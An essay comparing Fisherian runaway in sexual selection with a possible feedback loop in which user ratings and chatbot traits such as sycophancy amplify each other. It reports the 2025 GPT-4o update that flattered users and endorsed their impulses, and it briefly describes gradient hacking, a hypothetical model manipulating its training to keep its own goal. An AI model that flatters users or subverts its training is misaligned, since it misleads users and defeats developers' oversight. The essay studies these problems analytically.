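# Fisherian runaway as a model of how user tastes and preference-trained AI traits change together

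## The question and the two processes it compares

Fisherian runaway is a process in evolutionary biology in which a mating preference and the trait it favours push each other to extremes. Ronald Fisher sketched it in 1915 and set it out in 1930, and the peacock's tail is the standard example. A similar loop may exist between AI models and the people who use them. Chatbots shape what their users like, and developers train later chatbots on those users' ratings, so in principle user tastes and chatbot traits could push each other further than either would have gone alone.

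Flattery makes the easiest illustration. The loop would run like this:

1. A chatbot flatters its users a little more than the facts warrant.
2. After some months users come to expect flattery, and a plain answer strikes them as cold.
3. They now rate flattering answers higher than they would have done at the start.
4. The developer trains the next release on those ratings. The new chatbot flatters more, and users get used to that level in turn.

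Fisherian runaway requires both a trait and a taste to change. The trait is a measurable tendency of the model's outputs, such as how often they agree with the user. The taste is how strongly a user favours more of that trait when rating or choosing outputs. If users' taste for agreement stayed constant, their ratings would still push the model towards agreeing, but the push would never grow stronger.

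### Ornament and mate choice

An ornament is a conspicuous feature that helps an animal win mates, such as a crest, a song or a long tail. In mate choice, members of one sex, most often the females, prefer some partners to others. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes a well-known case, the long-tailed widowbird of Africa. A breeding male grows six to eight tail feathers about half a metre long, while his wing measures about 15 centimetres. In 1982 the biologist Malte Andersson trimmed the tails of some males and glued the feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails mated more. Those with shortened tails held their territories just as long as the rest, so the extra length apparently did little for a male except attract females.

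Tails like these bothered Charles Darwin because natural selection ought to remove a feature that takes energy to grow and makes its owner easier to catch. In 1860 he told the botanist Asa Gray that the sight of a peacock's feather made him sick. His answer, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), was that showy males leave more offspring because females choose them. As Rosenthal and Ryan note in a 2022 review of research on mate choice, Darwin credited animals with a "taste for the beautiful" but did not speculate about where the taste came from. Fisher's explanation was that offspring tend to inherit both a choosy mother's preference and their father's ornament, so selection for the ornament also spreads the preference.

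### How a rating becomes a changed model

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, partly on human judgments, to make it a usable assistant. They need those judgments because much of what people want from an assistant can't be checked against a correct answer. A program can check a sum, but it can't check which poem is better or which tone is kinder, to use the examples from RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of an online course on training models from human feedback.

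In standard preference training, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The developer collects many such choices and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and training adjusts the scores so that the wider the gap between two answers, the more likely it is that people picked the higher-scoring one. The chatbot then answers new prompts, the reward model scores those answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the raters tended to prefer flattery, the reward model learns to score it higher, and the chatbot learns to flatter even though no one specified that as a goal.

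Companies also use feedback from their customers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The company combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It then gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. User taste can therefore affect both training and the company's decision about which candidate to release. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

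This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means affirming a user's views, actions or work beyond what the facts or merits support. Researchers have not used the term consistently. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, found that researchers have applied it to agreeing with false claims, praising excessively and withholding corrective feedback. These differences matter for the runaway question because users might develop a taste for praise while still disliking wrong answers.

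There is no sharp line between ratings and engagement signals, which are records of use, such as return visits or session length, that a company uses to measure success. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers trained classifiers on the behaviour of live users. One classifier estimated how likely a user was to continue the conversation after a possible reply, and another how likely the user was to give that reply a thumbs-up. The developers used both to select replies for the training data. They tried other signals and found them less reliable, and they left open how best to use any of these signals in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns directly from scores.

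*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more direct route, using a reward model to predict how often users will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the rate among live users, and Love reactions correlated with long-term retention. The developers kept separate checks on factuality and safety because the score alone mostly captured positive tone. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that needs no ratings and learns from what users type next.

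### Whose ratings count

The loop works only if the model has influenced the tastes of the people who rate its answers. Many of the judgments used to train reward models come from paid raters, who follow written instructions to compare answers, often to prompts that someone else wrote. A chatbot could change its users' tastes for years without affecting those judgments. A daily user's thumbs-up, however, reflects any effect the chatbot has already had on that person's expectations.

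The separation is incomplete. Paid raters use chatbots in their own time and read text that chatbots wrote, so their tastes may drift along with everyone else's, only less and later. But raters can be told to mark down flattery, and customers get no such instruction. Some rewards don't involve current human taste at all, such as when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem. How strongly the loop could act on a given product depends on how its developer mixes these sources. OpenAI's account lists the kinds of signal but not their weights.

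### Who has drawn the comparison

Writers on AI have used Fisher's process before, mostly for other purposes. Kidd (2022), in *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared it with gradient hacking, a hypothetical failure in which a model acquires its own goal and manipulates its training to preserve that goal. Kidd concluded that runaway is not gradient hacking, because nothing in a population of peafowl plans or enforces the preference for big tails. Kidd did find a similarity in the role of a proxy. Tail size is easy to see and at first indicates vigour, so selection favours it and amplifies it well past the point of usefulness. Kidd also observed that ordinary model training has no population, which anyone applying Fisher's argument to AI has to address. The post is about what happens inside training and does not cover users or their tastes.

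The same is true of two biological treatments from 2026. Soubki and Tan use the widowbird to introduce a study of traits that rise during training because they happen to accompany reward, but the reward is a fixed rule, so there is no taste that could change. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies population genetics to successive generations of models, but the mating is between models, when developers average their weights or train one on another's output. An older work, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), comes closer to describing flattery. It argues that the AI designs that please will be the ones that spread, which could favour telling users what they want to hear. That is natural selection by the market, and it would operate even if what users want to hear never changed.

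Researchers who study users have started from the other side of the loop, asking how chatbots affect what people want. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) warns that people may grow accustomed to affirmation after long exposure. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had people talk with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Those given a warm, relationship-seeking version became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those given a cool one, although they enjoyed the warm version less as the weeks went by. Kirk and colleagues raise the possibility of "self-reinforcing cycles of demand". Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot can raise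 the standard by which people judge their friends and family. Both groups use the vocabulary of psychology, not sexual selection. Neither retrained a model on its participants' answers, so they observed at most one half of the loop.

Researchers who study culture have described in words how user tastes and AI models influence each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a "continuous feedback loop" in which user choices train AI models, which then shape later preferences. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes much the same process. *Runaway Coevolution*, an unsigned web entry in You On AI Field Guide, compares growing dependence on AI tools to the peacock's tail but offers no model or data.

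As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full Fisher model of AI and its users. Such a model would need a measured trait, a measured taste, and an estimate of how far the two vary together (their covariance). The closest work is *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026). In each round, a model generates candidates, a simulated user picks those closest to their current taste, and the model retrains on the picks. The user's taste then shifts slightly towards the average of what the retrained model produces. An earlier work, *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), coupled a recommendation algorithm to a user whose preferences it alters, but a recommender picks among items and does not learn to produce new ones.

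The experiment used an image generator. When the simulated user began with a taste for aeroplanes, aeroplanes went from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds, and a user who began with a taste for cats got cats in the same way. When 90% of each training batch came from a fixed collection of real photographs, the mix of subjects stayed close to even. This damping by outside data is an important result. The rise in aeroplanes looks like a runaway, but the taste for them started at the highest value the system allows, so it had no room to grow. Changing the speed at which taste adapts left the outcome much the same, which suggests that a strong taste present from the start produced most of the effect. The main analysis also has only one collective taste, so it has no variation among users that could be correlated with anything. The paper cites neither Fisher nor Russell Lande, who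 gave Fisher's argument its modern mathematical form.

### What a runaway would need

For the loop to run away, ratings must move the trait, the trait must move tastes, and the combined effect must exceed the counter-pressure.

The GPT-4o episode is decent evidence that ratings can move a trait. OpenAI believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, but the update also included changes to memory and training data, and the company's early assessment was that each of these may have contributed. The episode is not evidence that tastes changed. The public had the update for only a few days, and the small group who tried it beforehand already seemed to like it, as one would expect if people simply enjoy flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should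 catch flattery that people tire of, but it also gives more weight to the users whose tastes have been exposed to the model longest.

It is harder to establish whether AI traits change users' tastes, and the direction of any change matters as much as its size. People might come to want more of what a chatbot gives them, or they might get bored with it, which would weaken the loop in each cycle. Kirk and colleagues saw signs of both in the same experiment.

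Counter-pressure is anything in training or use that pushes a trait back down as it grows, such as a reward for accuracy, a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, or complaints from customers. The outcome depends on how strong it is relative to the other two effects. Suppose flattery rises by one unit, users adapt, and their ratings help train a new release, with a net effect of a further half unit. If each increase leads to another half as large, the increases shrink and the total never exceeds two units. If one unit instead leads to a further 1.2, each release adds more than the last until something outside the loop stops the growth. Fisher's argument about birds concerns the same comparison, with generations in place of releases.

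## How a preference and an ornament run away together

Fisher (1930), in the chapter *Sexual Reproduction and Sexual Selection*, argued that an animal's taste in mates evolves as an organ does, spreading if the animals that have it leave more descendants. In 1915 he had already defended the reality of mate choice against Alfred Russel Wallace, who denied that female birds choose males for their plumage. Such preferences are hardest to explain in species such as peafowl, in which the male gives his offspring only his genes and the hen gets no food or help in return for being choosy. Lande and Arnold (1985) credit Fisher with filling a major gap in Darwin's theory by proposing how a preference could evolve in these species.

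### Fisher's argument

In a hypothetical bird species, males vary in tail length and females vary in how much they care about it. At first, a slightly longer tail helps a male survive. Females who prefer long-tailed males therefore have sons who do a little better than average, and the preference spreads. Fisher stressed that this first advantage can be very small.

Once many females share the preference, a long-tailed male also gains by attracting more mates, and this second advantage grows as the preference strengthens. Beyond some length the tail starts to hinder survival instead of helping it, but tails keep getting longer while the extra matings outweigh the deaths. The preference keeps strengthening too, because choosy females still have sons who out-reproduce other females' sons.

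Fisher concluded that the tail and the preference must advance together "with ever-increasing speed", in what he called a "runaway process". If nothing checked it, its speed would be proportional to the development already reached, as with compound interest.

The argument depends on the same animals inheriting genes for a long tail and genes for preferring one. Both sexes carry both sets of genes, but only males grow the long tail and only females use the preference. A choosy female passes on her own preference genes and, because of the mate she picked, genes for a long tail, so her sons and daughters inherit both. When her sons attract more mates than their rivals, they spread the preference genes along with the tail genes. As Day (2000) explains, females who choose conspicuous males are incidentally choosing males who carry genes for the preference.

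This association can form in a single generation. Suppose each animal carries one tail gene and one preference gene. Half the animals have the long-tail version, half have the choosy version, and the two occur independently. Choosy females mate only with long-tailed males, and the others mate at random. After one generation, 69% of offspring with the choosy version also have the long-tail version, compared with 56% of the rest. Among carriers of the long-tail version, 55% carry the choosy version, compared with 50% of all offspring. Anything that favours long tails will now also favour the preference. The genes can be on different chromosomes, because the choice of mate brings them together.

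Fisher expected every runaway to stop. Eventually the ornament kills so many males that the losses cancel the gain in matings, and both the ornament and the preference stop changing. The runaway also slows if so few males survive to breed that almost any of them can find mates, because being preferred is then less of an advantage. Fisher thought the stable period would last far longer than the runaway, so most living species would be past theirs.

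### Lande's equations

Fisher made this argument in words. Grether and Hopkins (2024), in *Sexual Selection and Speciation*, note that biologists now widely accept his basic explanations but took another 50 years to model them formally and test them. According to Kuijper, Pen and Weissing (2012), in *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory*, many were sceptical because Fisher drew such large conclusions from an indirect effect. Russell Lande showed with a 1981 model that the effect could work but need not lead to a runaway.

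Lande assumed that many genes influence the ornament and many others influence the preference. Every female mates, males give no care, and a female's preference has no effect on her own survival or fertility. When selection is weak, three equations describe the change from one generation to the next:

Δz = ½Gβ

Δy = ½Bβ

β = y − (z − θ)/w²

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is the average size of the ornament among males, and Δz is its change in one generation.
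- y is the average strength of the female preference, and Δy is its change. At y = 0.1, each extra unit of ornament makes a male about 10% more likely to be chosen.
- θ is the ornament size at which males survive best.
- w² measures how forgiving natural selection is. The larger it is, the less a male suffers for departing from θ.
- G is the genetic variance of the ornament, meaning how much males differ in it because of genes they can pass on.
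- B is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference, the association that mate choice creates.
- β is the net selection on the ornament. The preference pushes it up, and the survival cost, (z − θ)/w², pulls it down.

The ½ appears because selection acts only on fathers, who supply half of each offspring's genes. The second equation also contains β, which describes selection on the ornament, because nothing selects the preference directly in this model. The preference changes only because its genes tend to be inherited with the ornament's. *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* (Mead and Arnold, 2004) describes how a biologist could measure B by breeding many males and comparing the ornaments of each male's sons with the preferences of his daughters.

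Evolution stops when β is zero. Setting β = 0 in the third equation gives

y = (z − θ)/w²

This is a straight line with slope 1/w² on a graph of preference against ornament. Biologists call it the line of equilibria. Every point on it is an equilibrium because a stronger preference can always balance an ornament that reduces survival more.

Whether a population approaches the line or leaves it depends on what happens to β, which is also the population's vertical distance from the line. In one generation the preference rises by ½Bβ, which adds to β, and the ornament grows by ½Gβ, which raises the survival cost by ½Gβ/w². The net change is therefore

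Δβ = ½(B − G/w²)β

If B is smaller than G/w², the gap shrinks and the population settles on the line. If B is larger, the gap grows and the population runs away. Dividing by G gives the usual condition for runaway, B/G > 1/w². B/G is how much the preference rises for each unit the ornament grows, and 1/w² is the rise needed to offset the ornament's increasing harm to survival.

### A worked example

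Let G = 1 and w² = 25, so the threshold 1/w² is 0.04. The population starts with the ornament at its best size for survival, z = θ = 0, and a weak preference, y = 0.1. In the first generation the ornament grows by 0.05, which adds 0.002 to the survival penalty.

With B = 0.02, the preference rises by only 0.001 in that generation, more slowly than the cost, and the gap from the line shrinks by 1% a generation. With B = 0.06, the preference rises by 0.003, faster than the cost, and the gap grows by 1% a generation.

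| Generation | Ornament, B = 0.02 | Preference, B = 0.02 | Ornament, B = 0.06 | Preference, B = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 3.2 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 8.5 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 4.3 | 0.19 | 31.6 | 1.99 |
| Eventually | 5 | 0.20 | no limit | no limit |

For the first 50 generations the two populations look fairly alike, so someone who measured only tails could not easily tell which one was running away.

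The stable population still ends up with an ornament that lowers males' survival. Lande modeled survival as a bell-shaped curve, on which a male with z = 5 survives only 61% as well as one at the optimum. An extravagant tail therefore doesn't prove that a runaway occurred. Mead and Arnold think stable outcomes may be more common in nature because they need less extreme genetic values.

In the runaway case, by about generation 141, males with an average ornament would be less than 1% as likely to survive as males at the optimum. The runaway would still continue in the model, which assumes an unlimited population and constant B and G. In a real population, something would stop it first, perhaps one of Fisher's checks or extinction.

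The starting preference also affects where a stable population settles. If y starts at 0.2 instead of 0.1, with B = 0.02, the ornament settles at 10 and the preference at 0.4. A population that starts below the line goes the other way, and its ornament shrinks. Once a population is on the line, selection does not hold it at any particular point, so chance can move it along the line. This is one explanation for why closely related species differ so much in their ornaments.

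### Kirkpatrick's two-gene model

Mark Kirkpatrick reached a similar conclusion in 1982 from very different assumptions. In his model, one gene determines whether a male has the ornament, and another determines whether a female prefers ornamented males or mates at random. The ornament reduces a male's survival by a fraction s. A choosy female favours an ornamented male over a plain one by odds of a to 1.

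Kuijper and colleagues work through the equations, which again give a line of equilibria. Suppose the ornament reduces survival by 20% and choosy females favour it three to one. A rare ornament then spreads only if more than 12.5% of females are choosy. If more than 30% are, it spreads to every male. Between 12.5% and 30%, the population can hold a stable mixture of ornamented and plain males. This supports Fisher's 1915 view that a preference must first become reasonably common for some other reason.

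This model has no runaway in Fisher's sense, because its ornament is either present or absent and so can't keep growing. It is useful as a check on Lande's model because the two assume different genetics, yet in both a preference can spread without benefiting the female herself, only because its genes are inherited along with those of a successful ornament.

### The shape of the preference

The equations above use an open-ended preference, under which more ornament is always more attractive. Lande also considered a peaked preference, which he called absolute. Each female has a favourite size, and males on either side of it attract her less. Now let y stand for the average favourite size and v for how far a male can depart from it before she loses interest. Net selection on the ornament becomes

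β = (y − z)/v² − (z − θ)/w²

Two things now slow the ornament's growth. A larger ornament reduces survival more, and it brings males closer to the size that females already want, so further growth gives them less of a mating advantage. Runaway requires B/G to exceed 1 + v²/w², so the favourite size must rise by more than one unit for every unit the ornament grows. That can happen only if females differ genetically in their favourites more than males differ in their ornaments. Using more general models, Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000) also found that open-ended preferences are particularly prone to runaway and that peaked ones need very large differences between females.

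In Lande's third version, the relative preference, a female favours males who exceed the current average by a certain amount. If tails get longer, the length she favours rises automatically. In *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, Roff and Fairbairn (2014) compared peaked and relative preferences in simulated populations of 10,000 animals, with 100 genes for each trait. Unlike Lande, they let the genetic variances and covariance evolve, and they limited each female to inspecting at most 5, 20 or 100 males.

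Peaked preferences never produced a runaway, but relative preferences always did when the ornament did not reduce survival. When it did, the outcome depended on how many males a female could inspect. A limit of 5 produced no runaway, while limits of 20 and 100 produced one in every case, and those simulated populations headed for extinction. In the 20 species for which Roff and Fairbairn found estimates, females typically inspected about three males, so the limit of 5 is the closest to what most animals do.

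In the simulations where runaway occurred despite a survival cost, the ornament moved by more than six standard deviations, while the inherited preference moved by about half a standard deviation. Females kept preferring ornaments that exceeded the average by roughly the same amount, and that average kept rising. Whether this should be called Fisherian is debatable, since Fisher described a preference that itself grows stronger.

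Roff and Fairbairn also found that the genetic correlation between preference and ornament, which is the covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1, was usually below 0.2. A runaway can still happen when the correlation is low. In the worked example, B = 0.06 would correspond to a correlation of 0.06 if the preference had the same genetic variance as the ornament, and that was enough for a runaway because natural selection was so weak. But a low correlation makes the process slow, and Roff and Fairbairn concluded that rapid joint evolution is unlikely in natural populations.

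### What happens when choosing has a cost

Lande and Kirkpatrick both assumed that being choosy does not reduce a female's survival or reproduction. Even a slight reduction changes the result, and in reality a choosy female may spend time and energy comparing males, expose herself to predators, or fail to mate at all.

On the line of equilibria, an ornamented male's gain in matings exactly cancels his loss in survival. His sons will do no better overall than anyone else's, so a female gains nothing by choosing him. If choosing lowers her own survival or fertility at all, the preference weakens. The ornament is then too large for the preference that remains, and it shrinks. The population moves down the line to the only equilibrium left, where females no longer choose and the ornament is the best size for survival.

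A term for the cost makes this exact. Let H be the genetic variance of the preference and c the strength of selection against it. Leaving aside a small knock-on effect on the ornament, the second equation becomes

Δy = ½(Bβ − Hcy)

The ornament stops changing only when β = 0. The equation then reduces to −½Hcy, which is zero only if y is zero.

Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee showed in 1991 how females can stay choosy even when choosing puts them at a disadvantage. An elaborate ornament is easier to spoil than to improve, so random mutations tend to reduce it. Suppose they shrink the average ornament by u each generation. For the ornament to hold steady, selection must increase it by the same amount, so ½Gβ must equal u. This keeps β above zero, so ornamented males have a small net advantage. Choosy females therefore have slightly fitter sons, which can offset the disadvantage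 of choosing.

In the earlier stable example, G = 1, B = 0.02 and w² = 25. If we add H = 0.5, c = 0.01 and u = 0.005, the preference settles at 0.04 and the ornament at a modest 0.75. Without the mutation bias, both would return to zero. With neither the cost nor the bias, they would have settled at 0.2 and 5.

Day showed that migration can have the same effect as mutation if males with smaller ornaments keep arriving from elsewhere. In both cases, a choosy female gains by avoiding less ornamented males only if such males keep entering the population.

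A cost also makes runaway harder but not impossible. In the equations above, the point at zero becomes unstable when B exceeds G/w² + Hc, so the cost adds Hc to the old threshold. Hall and colleagues found in their broader models that runaway remains possible if preferences and ornaments match closely enough among mated pairs. Kuijper and colleagues describe cases with small costs in which the ornament and the preference rise and fall in a cycle forever instead of growing endlessly.

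### Other explanations of ornaments

The best-known alternative is that ornaments indicate quality. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that only a vigorous male can survive with an ornament that handicaps him. A female who chooses him gets healthier offspring of both sexes, whereas in Fisher's process her only benefit is attractive sons. In some species the male also helps raise the young, and a female would benefit directly from choosing a male whose ornament indicated good care.

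The version based on good genes has two difficulties. First, constant choice of the best males should use up the genetic differences between them, and so remove the reason to choose. One proposed answer is that a male's condition depends on so many genes that mutation keeps supplying new differences. Second, the benefit is small if the preference has little effect on the ornament of the mate a female obtains, or if the ornament is a poor guide to overall fitness.

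Mead and Arnold argue that textbooks are wrong to present good genes and the Fisher process as competitors. If females choose ornamented males for their health, the genes for preference and ornament still end up together, and Fisher's process operates as well. They found runaway in every family of models they reviewed, including good-genes models. This seems right to me in theory, but it makes the animal evidence harder to interpret, because finding that showy males are healthy doesn't rule out a runaway.

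Sensory bias differs more sharply from Fisher's account, because the preference comes before the ornament. Animals' eyes, ears and brains evolved for finding food and avoiding danger, and as a by-product, animals may be attracted to certain colours, shapes or sounds. Males then evolve ornaments that exploit this attraction. Male swordtail fish, for example, have a long extension of the tail fin called a sword, which males of the related platyfish lack. In 1990, Alexandra Basolo found that female platyfish preferred males of their own species to which she had attached artificial swords. Sensory bias can also supply the initial preference that Fisher's process needs. To show that a runaway followed, a biologist would need evidence that the preference strengthened after the ornament appeared.

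Under chase-away selection, unlike Fisherian runaway, the preference weakens as the ornament becomes more exaggerated. William Rice and Brett Holland proposed in 1998 that males may exploit an attraction that leads females into harmful matings. Females who resist do better, so resistance spreads, and males evolve stronger signals to overcome it. Pizzari and Snook, who examined what it would take to demonstrate this process, describe it as one sex manipulating the other, which evolves to resist.

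Whether displays escalate depends on how females resist them. Kuijper and colleagues report that escalation is common in models where females raise the level of display they require. If females instead become insensitive to differences between males, a larger display doesn't help a male, and evolution is likely to stop.

### The evidence from animals

Andersson's experiment with widowbirds shows that females prefer tails longer than the ones males naturally grow, so something other than female preference must be limiting tail length. But the experiment tested only one generation's choices and did not measure whether the preference is inherited, whether its genes accompany those for long tails, or whether it was weaker in the past. We would expect the same result if long tails indicated male quality, if females had a sensory bias toward them, or if Fisher's process were at work.

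Selection experiments test the mechanism more directly. The experimenter breeds only from males with large ornaments, or only from males with small ones, and does not select on female preference. If the preference also changes, it must be genetically associated with the ornament. This association is the B in Lande's equations.

Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo bred stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks, selecting males for wide or narrow eye span over 13 generations. Females from the unselected and wide-span lines preferred males with wide spans, but females from the narrow-span line came to prefer narrow ones. This is good evidence that selection on an ornament can also change the preference for it, and even reverse it.

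Results in guppies were less consistent. In a study published in 1994, Anne Houde selected males for more or less orange colouring and found that female preference for orange shifted in the same direction. Breden and Hornaday published a similar experiment that year and found no such shift. In sticklebacks, Theo Bakker compared brothers with sisters in 1993 and found a positive genetic correlation between the males' red colouring and the females' preference for it.

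These results support Fisher's claim about inheritance, but they don't show whether a population will settle or run away, because B is positive in both of Lande's outcomes, as it was in the worked example. To tell the outcomes apart, a biologist would also need the genetic variance of the ornament, the strength of natural selection against it and the shape of the preference, all from the same population. Mead and Arnold's 2004 survey of the field found no data on how strongly selection acts directly on preferences, or on whether the genetic covariance between ornament and preference stays stable over time. A 2014 review by Michael Greenfield and colleagues pooled the published estimates of the correlation and found it weak overall.

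If Fisher was right that runaways are brief and the standstills after them long, a biologist who measures a living species will usually do so after any runaway has ended. By then, the population could look the same as one that moved steadily to its line of equilibria without a runaway, with the same long tails, the same strong preference and no further change in either.

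## What would take the place of inheritance

Most elements of Fisher's argument have a counterpart in chatbots and their users. The exception is inheritance, in which a preference and the ornament it favours are passed on together.

### Matching the parts

A model trait is a good counterpart to an ornament. Kidd's objection was that ordinary training has no population for selection to act on, but Soubki and colleagues supply one by treating the answers a model might give as its members. A training step makes some answers likelier and others less likely, and the average level of the trait changes by

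ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter, and a step makes each of those 1.2 times as likely and each of the others 0.8 times as likely. Flattery rises from 50% to 60% of answers. This is the selection part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes between generations. As in biology, training can't select for a trait that no answer shows.

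This covariance, Cov(ω, s), is easy to confuse with the B in Lande's equations, which relates a trait to the preference for it rather than to its success. Soubki and colleagues estimated only Cov(ω, s).

User taste, like a hen's preference, determines which variants succeed, but it has a different origin. A hen in Lande's model keeps the preference she was born with, while a user's taste may change within a month. Hens and cocks also share a gene pool, whereas users and chatbots are more like bees and flowers. Bees affect which flowers reproduce but inherit nothing from them.

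Giving an AI response a thumbs-up, like choosing a mate, helps the chosen trait spread. But mating also produces offspring that carry both the chooser's preference and her mate's ornament, while a rating produces no new users. The rating does leave a trace of the rater's taste in the reward model, but next year's users don't get their tastes from that model.

Each release starts a new generation of the model, but not of its users. The same person may rate several releases in a year, each with expectations shaped by the previous one. Developers can also restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew its flattering update, whereas a bird population cannot return to an earlier generation.

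Counter-pressure that strengthens as a trait grows resembles the way longer tails reduce survival. But the developer sets much of this pressure and can change it between releases. For instance, a penalty for departing from the starting model limits a trait only if the starting model stays the same. If each release starts from the previous one, the trait can move a little further every time, as though the best tail length for survival increased along with the tails.

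### The missing link

In Lande's equations, the preference changes only through B, its genetic covariance with the ornament. If B = 0 in the earlier worked example, the ornament settles at 2.5 and the preference stays at 0.1.

Users inherit nothing from chatbots, so an AI version of the process needs something else to change their tastes. Exposure to the trait might do this directly. Users might also self-select, so that those who like the trait supply more of the ratings. Or AI judges might replace the users, and a judge can be derived from the same earlier model as the chatbot it rates.

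### Exposure

Biologists have worked out what happens when experience changes a preference. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* (Bailey and Moore, 2012) uses the field cricket *Teleogryllus oceanicus* as an example. In some populations a mutation leaves many males unable to sing, so the males' genes determine how much song a young female hears. Females who have heard more attractive songs become choosier.

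Bailey and Moore add this effect to the usual model. A female's preference becomes the sum of her own inherited and other influences and a social term, Ψt, where t is the trait of the males she has met and Ψ (psi) measures how strongly it affects her. If the average male trait rises by one unit, the average preference rises by Ψ, even if no preference gene has changed. The condition for runaway becomes

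B/G + Ψ > α

where α is the slope of the line of equilibria, or 1/w² in Lande's version. Exposure and inheritance simply add together, so a large enough Ψ can produce a runaway when B is zero. In the worked example, Ψ = 0.06 with no genetic covariance gives the same figures, generation by generation, as B = 0.06 gave without exposure.

Exposure can also start the process. If a slightly larger ornament helps males survive, natural selection enlarges it, and a positive Ψ raises the preference at the same time, before any genetic association exists. A negative Ψ works against runaway because females who meet showier males become less choosy. Among isolated populations of the cricket, estimates of Ψ ranged from about −0.6 to 0.4, so exposure can have either effect even within one species.

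Exposure is the most direct substitute for inheritance in the case of chatbots, and it requires only that people who get more of a trait come to want more of it. But someone used to a certain amount of praise may simply like that amount, which is a peaked taste. Under Lande's peaked preference, runaway requires the favourite level to rise by more than one unit for each unit the trait grows. Bailey and Moore define Ψ, the effect of exposure on preference, as lying between −1 and 1, so exposure alone could never meet that condition.

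Models of sexual imprinting, in which young animals learn a parent's appearance and later use it to judge mates, illustrate how a learned liking for the familiar favours traits that are already common. Ihara and Feldman (2003), in *Evolution of disassortative and assortative mating preferences based on imprinting*, found that a preference for mates resembling the parent was unlikely to evolve. When they assumed that unlike pairs had fewer young, a trait that reduced survival by 1% took over only if more than 55% of the population had it at the start.

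An exposure effect is also easier to undo than an inherited preference. In Bailey and Moore's equation, the social part of the preference disappears if the males lose the ornament. People would presumably adjust more slowly, but a user who switched to a plainer chatbot might get used to it too.

### Users who sort themselves

Ratings can shift towards a trait even if no individual changes their mind. Suppose half of a chatbot's users pick the flattering answer over the plain one 80% of the time, and the other half pick it 40% of the time. If everyone rates equally often, flattery wins 60% of comparisons. The next release therefore flatters more, so the first group uses it more and the second group gradually leaves. Once the first group supplies three times as many ratings as the second, flattery wins 70%. To the developer, this looks like a growing taste for flattery.

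Sorting is closer to Fisher's process than exposure is in one respect, because it depends on differences among the choosers. People whose taste matches the trait gain influence as the trait grows, much as choosy hens gain descendants. It also matches tastes with traits if several chatbots compete and each attracts the users who like its manner.

But sorting can't raise flattery's win rate above 80%, the rate it reaches once everyone in the second group has left. Birds are less limited, because when many genes affect a preference, reshuffling them in each generation can produce hens choosier than any of their ancestors. Sorting only changes how much weight existing tastes receive, so for the rate to rise further, new users would have to acquire their tastes from the enthusiasts.

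### Tastes that people pass on

People acquire tastes from one another, and several models of runaway replace some or all genetic inheritance with this kind of transmission.

Boyd and Richerson (1985), in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, observed that people often choose whom to imitate by some outward marker of success or prestige. They called this indirect bias, because the marker also influences which of the admired person's other habits and beliefs spread. One of those beliefs may be that the marker is worth admiring. Imitators then pick up the marker and the admiration for it together, so the two become associated, as mate choice associates a trait with the preference for it in birds. If the bias is strong enough, both can run away, and the marker may grow well past any practical use. Boyd and Richerson's examples include the giant yams that farmers on the Pacific island of Pohnpei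 grew for prestige.

In *Sexual Selection with a Culturally Transmitted Mating Preference*, Laland (1994) kept the trait genetic but had children learn the preference from both parents or from their mothers alone. Like the fully genetic models, this model had a curve of equilibria, with many stable combinations of trait and preference. Once a preference had become reasonably common through chance, individual learning or social transmission, it could spread a trait, sometimes through the whole population, even if the trait lowered survival. A rare trait could take over in as few as 20 to 50 generations if there was a strong bias in how people passed on the preference, and in fewer than 100 if the bias was weak.

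Ihara, Aoki and Feldman (2003), in *Runaway sexual selection with paternal transmission of the male trait*, combined genetic and cultural transmission differently. Sons get the trait from their fathers, while genes and culture together determine the daughters' preference. If mothers only taught the preference to their daughters, the success of a trait passed from father to son would not help the preference spread, because no one would carry both. But sons can carry genes for the preference without using them, and an attractive son passes those genes to his own daughters.

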